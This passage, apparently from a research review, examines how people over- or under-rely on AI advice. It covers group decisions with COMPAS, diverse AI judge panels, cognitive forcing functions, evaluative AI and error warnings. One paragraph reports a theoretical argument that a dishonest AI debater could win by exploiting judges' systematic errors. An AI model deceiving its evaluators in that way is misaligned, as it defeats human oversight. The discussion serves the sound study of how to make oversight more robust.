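Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, so they showed more overreliance and less underreliance. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from individuals' accuracy (p = 0.452). According to the earlier break-even formula, following the AI more often in this way raises accuracy if the AI is right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right only slightly more often than that, so the groups had little to gain.

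In the chat records, many groups began by discussing the AI's prediction, and some used it to settle disagreements, which may explain why groups followed the AI. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." In a group of two, this gives the AI a third vote, which would be reasonable if its errors were independent of theirs. But both people had seen the prediction before forming an opinion, so the AI could influence their votes and also break the tie.

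When groups correctly overruled the AI, they were more confident than individuals who did so (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups confidently reject a prediction when a member strongly opposes it, and tend to accept it when members disagree but none has a strong opinion.

The groups' decisions were also fairer by one of the three main measures of fairness. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while for groups the gap was 1.8 points (p = 0.028). The gap was smaller even though the groups relied more on COMPAS, which is known to overestimate the risk of Black defendants. The other two measures showed no significant difference, and a standard correction for testing three measures would raise the p-value for the first to about 0.08.

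The experiment cannot separate the effects of talking, having to agree, and seeing the AI's prediction first. The hypothetical voters in the debate experiments did none of these things as a group, since they answered separately after reading arguments for both sides. To keep its members' errors independent, a hiring committee could ask them for written judgments before showing them the AI's advice or one another's opinions.

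### An AI that argues against the consensus

Some researchers have tried to make group discussion more critical by having an AI play devil's advocate. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives the instructions for one such system, used in choosing between job applicants. The AI must identify the group's current favourite and argue for a rival in no more than 75 words, without inventing facts about the applicants.

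The system would object to a right consensus as readily as to a wrong one, so only the content of its objection can help the group judge whether the consensus is wrong. Suppose the consensus is right in 70 of 100 cases. If the objections lead the group to abandon 20% of its wrong decisions and 10% of its right ones, it corrects six errors and makes seven new ones. To become more accurate, the group would have to abandon wrong decisions at more than 2.3 times the rate of right ones.

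An objection may also make it easier for a member with doubts to speak. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member reported feeling less isolated with an AI devil's advocate and said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But junior members described its influence on the decisions as subtle, and one thought it was not worth the extra mental effort if the outcome stayed the same. These comments suggest that the system made dissent more comfortable, but not whether it made decisions more accurate.

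### Do diverse panels make fewer errors?

The example of the two tax offices assumes that their auditors make different mistakes. Researchers have hardly tested whether panel members with different beliefs or backgrounds make different mistakes when they evaluate AI output.

Chiang and colleagues examined whether members of a group differed in how a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge influenced their judgments. Before the main experiment, each participant had judged eight other defendants without AI advice, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how much each factor influenced each person. They counted a group as highly diverse if every two members differed in the direction of at least one of these influences.

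The 13 highly diverse groups agreed with the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups (p = 0.033), but they were not reliably more accurate. They also treated otherwise identical Black and white defendants less equally, tending to predict that the Black defendant would not reoffend. Chiang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few groups.

Smaller group size may also partly explain why the highly diverse groups relied less on the AI. A group of two qualifies as highly diverse if its members differ enough from each other, but in a group of three, every pair has to. If people's tendencies pointed in random directions, half of all groups of two would qualify, but only one in 16 groups of three.

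Carro and colleagues compared diverse and uniform panels directly, but only with AI judges. The uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The diverse panels drew on five models from three companies, and each judge had a different demographic description. The researchers also told some judges in each panel to start from a true general belief and others from a false one.

Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform panels of the same size fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The difference between these changes was statistically significant (p < 0.001). With panels of three, it was smaller and could have been due to chance. In the uniform panels, outnumbered judges often gave in to the majority and gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In the diverse panels, they gave up wrong answers more often.

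Requiring judges to reach a consensus did further harm. In uniform panels of three where most judges started from the true belief, it reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9%. Enlarging a uniform panel from three to seven judges did not significantly improve its votes, which is expected when most members share an error.

This comparison does not answer the question for people. The diverse panels differed in both their models and their demographic descriptions, so either could have produced the benefit. Some models may also have been better judges than Claude Sonnet 4, since diverse panels were more accurate even before they read the debates. Copies of one model probably resemble one another more than any three people do, which would exaggerate the weakness of a uniform panel. Carro and colleagues did not test votes by diverse panels, and they call all their panel results preliminary.

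Earlier research suggests that people and AI systems may judge better together. Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and language models outperformed groups of only people or only models. According to that study, people make more varied judgments, while language models are more accurate individually. In the chat-room experiment with two AI systems, by contrast, the researchers assigned the systems to opposite sides, so their combined opinions could not favor one side as two ordinary votes could.

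More advisers do not necessarily help a single evaluator either. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people predicted incomes correctly 73.7% of the time with three AI advisers and 70.6% with one. People also did better with three advisers than with one on a task about dating, but with five they did not do significantly better than with one on either task. Advice generally made people more confident, regardless of how many advisers gave it.

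Diversity may matter most when someone is trying to deceive the panel. In a theoretical paper discussed by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. In the tax example, a deceiver could argue only about restaurants. Three auditors from the office that distrusts cash businesses would then be right 28% of the time, while a panel with one auditor from the other office would be right 51% of the time. In the experiments, the AI debaters had to defend claims chosen by the researchers, so the results do not show how well any panel would resist an opponent who could look for its weak points.

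### Disagreements about values

All the calculations so far assume that one answer is right. If two evaluators disagree about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, at least one is mistaken, and a good procedure should show which. But if they disagree about whether a joke about a religion is too offensive for a chatbot to tell, both may have understood the joke and care about different things.

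Voudouris and colleagues point out that the feedback developers use to train AI systems comes from people whose values differ between individuals and cultures, and that biases such as anchoring also distort their judgments. More diverse raters can help with either problem, but a developer has to use their answers differently for each. Their errors may cancel out on a factual question, while on a question of values their answers reveal a disagreement that the developer needs to know about.

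A majority vote can hide such a disagreement. Suppose 20% of raters belong to the religion in the joke, and 80% of those raters find it offensive, compared with 10% of everyone else. Overall, 24% of raters object, but if a developer collects votes from randomly chosen panels of three, only about 15% of the panels will reject the joke. Weighting votes by confidence may not help, because raters outside the religion can be just as sure that the joke is harmless. Reporting ratings separately for each group would show the developer the disagreement, although someone would still have to decide how much the objections should count.

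Many evaluations mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. The decision to detain a defendant depends on the factual question of whether they will reoffend and on a value judgement about how much risk justifies detention. At MIT Solve, screeners could check whether an entry had a prototype, but whether they thought it deserved a judge's time depended partly on what they valued. An organisation that pools ratings on such cases could ask evaluators about the facts and the final decision separately, then use voting only for the facts. If a disagreement disappears once evaluators see the same evidence, it was probably factual. AISI limits its questions about pooling raters to outputs whose quality someone could in principle establish, so answering them would not settle how developers should combine conflicting values.

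## Experiments on interface design

An organisation can also try to reduce errors without adding evaluators, by changing what each evaluator sees or does before accepting the AI's advice. It can make evaluators think first, withhold the recommendation or part of the explanation, or warn them that the AI makes mistakes. Any of these changes could reduce overreliance simply by making evaluators more reluctant to accept advice, so it also matters whether they still accept advice that is right.

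### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision and prompts the person to analyse the case. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies these functions to AI-assisted writing and traces them to medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and a pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis.

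In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing functions with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. They suspected, in line with the heuristic account, that people form a general impression of an AI's competence instead of studying each explanation. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then picked a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both and gave figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. It misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

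In the simpler interfaces, the suggestion and explanation appeared at once. In the other three, participants had to do one of the following:

- answer first, then see the suggestion and decide whether to change their answer
- wait 30 seconds for the suggestion
- click a button to ask for it

These three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them. Its last row is calculated from the two above it.

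| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Participants accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 64% of the time when it appeared immediately and 48% of the time with forced reflection. Other mistakes on these meals were about equally common (27% and 26%), so when forced reflection kept people from accepting the wrong ingredient, they mostly found the right one. People without any AI still did much better on the same meals, so forced reflection undid less than half of the harm.

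The loss on right advice was only about five percentage points, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the loss cancelled most of the gain and overall accuracy hardly changed. By the earlier break-even formula, forced reflection would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time. This threshold is rough because it comes from rounded averages and because the loss on right advice may be due to chance.

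The benefit was also smaller for the whole decision, which included choosing a substitute. When the AI was wrong, 9% of these decisions were right with forced reflection, compared with 3% when the suggestion appeared immediately. Participants accepted the AI's wrong suggestion in full 26% of the time with forced reflection, compared with 30% when it appeared immediately, a difference that was not significant.

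Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design prevents overreliance and how much people like it. Participants found the forced-reflection systems more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). But they did not find the task harder, and the differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were not significant. The evidence for the trade-off is mainly that people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. This is a correlation, and they may have followed the system because they liked it, whatever its design.

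Lost time is a more certain drawback of making people wait. A breast specialist who reads 100 mammograms a day would spend 50 minutes waiting if each result took 30 seconds to appear.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median into high and low groups. When the AI was wrong, forced reflection raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The share who got the whole decision right rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to about 6% in the low group, but the rise in the low group was not significant.

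Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forced reflection mainly helps people high in need for cognition, meaning those who already enjoy thinking hard, and so could widen the gap between them and other people. The evidence is weak. They analysed the two groups separately and found a significant benefit only in the first, which does not show that the groups differ. Both groups also had nearly equal gains in finding the right ingredient. People high in need for cognition trusted and liked the forced-reflection designs less than the simple ones, while the others rated both about the same.

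*Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles language models play in people's decisions, cites findings that forced reflection can make automation bias worse. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. A doctor who has to dismiss the same prompt on every case may soon do so without reading it.

### Leaving a step to the evaluator

Giving people only part of an explanation is a less intrusive way to make them think, because they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tests this with two tasks. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Participants saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

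Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the verifiability account better than the idea that people's main problem is not thinking hard enough, because in that case leaving out a step should have helped. Someone can check a suggested path by adding up the lengths of its links, or check a correction against a rule of grammar, and a full explanation presumably makes this easier. Leaving out a step makes checking harder, which, on the cost-benefit account, gives people a reason not to check.

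A partial explanation might still be better than a full one that is persuasive but hard to check, as many of the written rationales in earlier experiments were. But it could also lead people to doubt correct suggestions, which would make it less useful. People with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations and performed better, so partial explanations may not be the best way to help people who dislike effortful thinking.

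### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller proposed a more radical change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* In his "evaluative AI", the evaluator chooses a possibility to consider, and the system shows the evidence for and against it without recommending an answer. For example, a doctor who suspects influenza could look at the evidence on influenza and then on pneumonia. Miller hopes this will stop people from settling on one answer too early. In experiments on this design, the evidence is usually calculated from the features of the case, unlike the two-sided arguments that Recchia and colleagues tested.

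Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, had online participants judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as its age and location. They calculated the weight of evidence of each feature for each price class, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this class) ÷ P(feature | the other classes)].

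A positive weight supports the class, and a negative weight counts against it.

One group saw the AI's predicted class and the evidence for it, a second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three classes without a prediction. Participants who saw the evidence for all three classes judged prices more accurately than those who saw the prediction, and showed less overreliance but slightly more underreliance. They also showed less underreliance than those who saw only the evidence for the hidden prediction. Because accuracy rose, a general reluctance to accept advice cannot alone explain the drop in overreliance.

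The design may have helped by making people compare the options before they reached the AI's answer, rather than by hiding the recommendation. Participants could still work out the recommendation by adding up the evidence for each price class. The three classes were equally common in the data, so the model would predict the one with the greatest total weight.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) did not find the same benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. They saw 20 characteristics of each individual, such as age, education and health, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. In the evaluative AI group, participants could click one button to see the evidence in favour and another to see the evidence against.

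| Help | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence, shown automatically | 0.185 | 56 |
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The AI's own estimates scored 0.178, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not significant after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.154). But evaluative AI did worst, and its difference from no help has a margin of error of about 0.04, so a substantial benefit is unlikely. A Brier score also combines all the cases, so readers cannot tell from it whether people resisted the AI's errors better but made worse use of its correct estimates.

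Evaluative AI is meant to return the thinking to the evaluator, but it evidently did not do so in this experiment. Participants did not find it more mentally demanding than the other kinds of help. Some avoided the extra work, and only 57 of the 91 people in this group opened both kinds of evidence for every case. When describing how they had decided, participants without help mentioned 3.1 of the characteristics on average, while those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6, the fewest of any group.

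The two experiments differ in ways that may explain their results. Le and colleagues showed participants the evidence automatically and gave them six features to compare. Kornowicz gave people 20 features and the option of ignoring the evidence, so using it carefully took more effort. Kornowicz's participants also judged only four cases each, which makes their individual scores less precise.

A third experiment suggests that removing an AI's recommendation can change the kind of mistakes people make even if accuracy stays the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants who explored evidence without a recommendation were about as accurate as those who saw only a recommendation, but took longer (48.5 seconds per set, compared with 28.9).

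To compare the mistakes, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the amount of evidence they require before saying yes. Let H be the share of present themes that a person accepts and F the share of absent themes they accept. Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

ability = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

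A higher threshold means the person requires more evidence. The baseline threshold was 1.16, which is cautious. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. Ability did not differ significantly between the groups.

Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias", but whether it does harm depends on the task. If the threshold of someone with an ability of 1 fell from 1.16 to 0.82, they would accept 37% of present themes instead of 25%, and 9% of absent ones instead of 5%. If half of the puzzles contained the theme, their accuracy would rise from about 60% to 64%. But if the same person were looking for ten matching files among 1,000, they would find about one more true match, while false matches would rise from about 48 to 92.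 In a criminal investigation, where a false match could lead to an accusation, the lower threshold could do serious harm.

### Warnings about AI errors

The interfaces described so far add work to each case, whereas a warning takes a few seconds at the start. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants classified images of tissue as positive or negative according to whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled 60 images without giving reasons. It got 50 right but mislabelled all ten images with one particular mixture of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light cells. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its mistake.

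In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and others read neither. In the second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, half read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated this comparison and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help.

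The table shows the average share of images that participants misclassified. The last column covers the kind of images that the AI had got wrong.

| Information given | AI wrong | AI right | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 2% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 1% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: neither | 29% | 1% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 2% | 14% |
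| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 1% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 1% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: warning, but no AI help | 4% | 3% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, people who read about errors resisted more of the AI's wrong labels, without a clear increase in mistakes when it was right. The task made this apparent improvement in judgment easy, because participants could see which colour was more common and so seldom had reason to doubt a correct label. A radiologist who becomes more sceptical of an AI cannot confirm its correct findings as easily.

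Vicente and Matute conclude that telling people about an AI's errors works better than telling them about its accuracy. Their direct comparison does not support this, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The clearest difference in the first experiment was between people who read "20% wrong" and people who read neither statement. This difference appeared only in the second half of the work with the AI, as people who had read neither statement came to follow the AI more.

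The general warning reduced mistakes on images the AI had labelled wrongly by about 13 percentage points in the second experiment and by three in the third, where the reduction was not significant. Both estimates are imprecise enough to be compatible, and their average, weighted by precision, is about nine points. A warning may therefore help a little during the work, but the AI still had a large influence in the third experiment, where people who had its help misclassified about a third of the images it got wrong, compared with 4% for people who worked alone.

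The warning may have had a more lasting benefit by keeping people from adopting the AI's mistake. In the third experiment, after the AI was turned off, unwarned participants still made significantly more of these errors than people who had never had help, while warned participants did not. But the nine-point gap between warned and unwarned participants was not significant, so this benefit also needs confirmation.

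These results also bear on the law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. This duty does not yet apply. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review. Vicente and Matute note that current legislation does not define adequate human supervision.

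Awareness that an AI makes errors seems to be too low a standard. In the first experiment, participants who had read nothing about errors estimated that 22% of the AI's labels were wrong, close to the true figure of 17%, and still followed many of the wrong ones. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who had worked with the AI said they had noticed errors, with or without the warning. The warning did not identify which labels to doubt. If a company met its duty with a warning alone, its overseers might know that the system errs and still accept many of its errors.

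### Messages about uncertainty and help that adapts

A system could instead tell people when a particular answer is doubtful. One of the simple interfaces that Buçinca and colleagues tested showed a sentence giving the AI's confidence only when the AI was unsure. Participants did not do significantly better with this sentence than with the explanation alone. In the theme puzzles, the interface that combined an explanation with signs of uncertainty made people less cautious, though Benk and Miller did not test the two elements separately.

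Wording that expresses doubt can help only if the AI expresses doubt more often when it is wrong and people respond to it sensibly. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. It words 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 20 of its 80 right answers cautiously. The cautious answers are wrong more often than the others, but most of them (20 of 35) are still right, as with the AI's low-confidence answers about beer reviews. The wording is therefore useful for choosing which answers to check, but not as a reason to reject them.

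An interface could use the same signal to decide when to make people reflect, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest. In their experiment, forced reflection raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. If people responded the same way to the 100 answers in the example, the results would be as follows.

| Answers that trigger forced reflection | Right answers gained | Right answers lost | Net change |
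|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 3.8 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| The 65 confident answers | 0.95 | 3.0 | −2.05 |
| The 35 cautious answers | 2.85 | 1.0 | +1.85 |

Making people reflect on every answer has no benefit here, while making them reflect only on the AI's cautious answers adds almost two right answers and takes up about a third of the time. The gain depends on how well the AI's caution matches its errors, because an AI that made its mistakes confidently would not trigger reflection when people needed it.

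Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of removing the person from cases where the AI was confident. They took the answers of 20 students who had seen the AI's probabilities for visual puzzles. When the probability of the AI's top answer was far enough above that of its second choice, they used the AI's answer. Otherwise, they kept the student's.

| | Students with probabilities | Automatic rule |
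|---|---|---|
| Accepted right AI answers | 75.8% | 95.0% |
| Corrected wrong AI answers | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| Final accuracy | 60.5% | 69.5% |

The rule did better because it stopped students from rejecting right answers, though it let slightly more errors through. This result comes from a calculation on existing answers, not a test with new people, who might pay less attention if they knew the system would settle the easy cases without them.

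An interface can adapt its help to the evaluator as well as to the case. Kornowicz cites a 2023 experiment in which people always received an explanation but saw the AI's recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be correct about the case than they were. They thought more independently and overrelied on the AI less. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter forms of forced reflection for people with a low need for cognition, who did not seem to mind the existing forms. Both ideas require information about the evaluator, and a system that misjudged someone's skill could withhold advice they needed.

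### Repeated tests and professional users

Most of these designs have had few tests, mainly with students or people recruited online.

| Design | Results so far | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Forced reflection | Less overreliance in the meal experiment; worse automation bias in some other work | Online workers; radiologists in studies of answering first |
| Partial explanations | Less overreliance than with no explanation in two tasks | People recruited online |
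| Evaluative AI | More accurate in one experiment; no significant gain in two | People recruited online |
| General warning | Fewer accepted errors in one experiment; no clear reduction in its repetition | People recruited online |
| Automatic acceptance of confident answers | More accurate in a calculation | Answers from 20 students |

Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing an AI's advice were less likely to use it, even though the AI was more accurate. The dermatologists who worked with CORA also answered first and relied too little on its advice. No comparison group saw CORA's answer immediately, so the order may not have been the cause. Still, answering first could lead experts to keep their wrong judgments as well as their correct ones.

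The meal experiment is a poor guide to how forced reflection would affect specialists, because its participants had no professional reputation to defend and little reason to prefer their own answer. A specialist who has just written down a diagnosis may be more reluctant to abandon it. Having to wait for the advice or ask for it would not commit specialists to an answer in the same way, but the experiment was too small to show whether the three designs differ in this respect.

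Evaluative AI might suit specialists better than lay people, because specialists know which possibilities to compare and can judge the evidence for each. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) uses evaluative AI as a framework for a long-running clinical case study. Such a study can identify what clinicians need from a system, but only a comparison with ordinary recommendations could show whether clinicians make fewer mistakes with evaluative AI.
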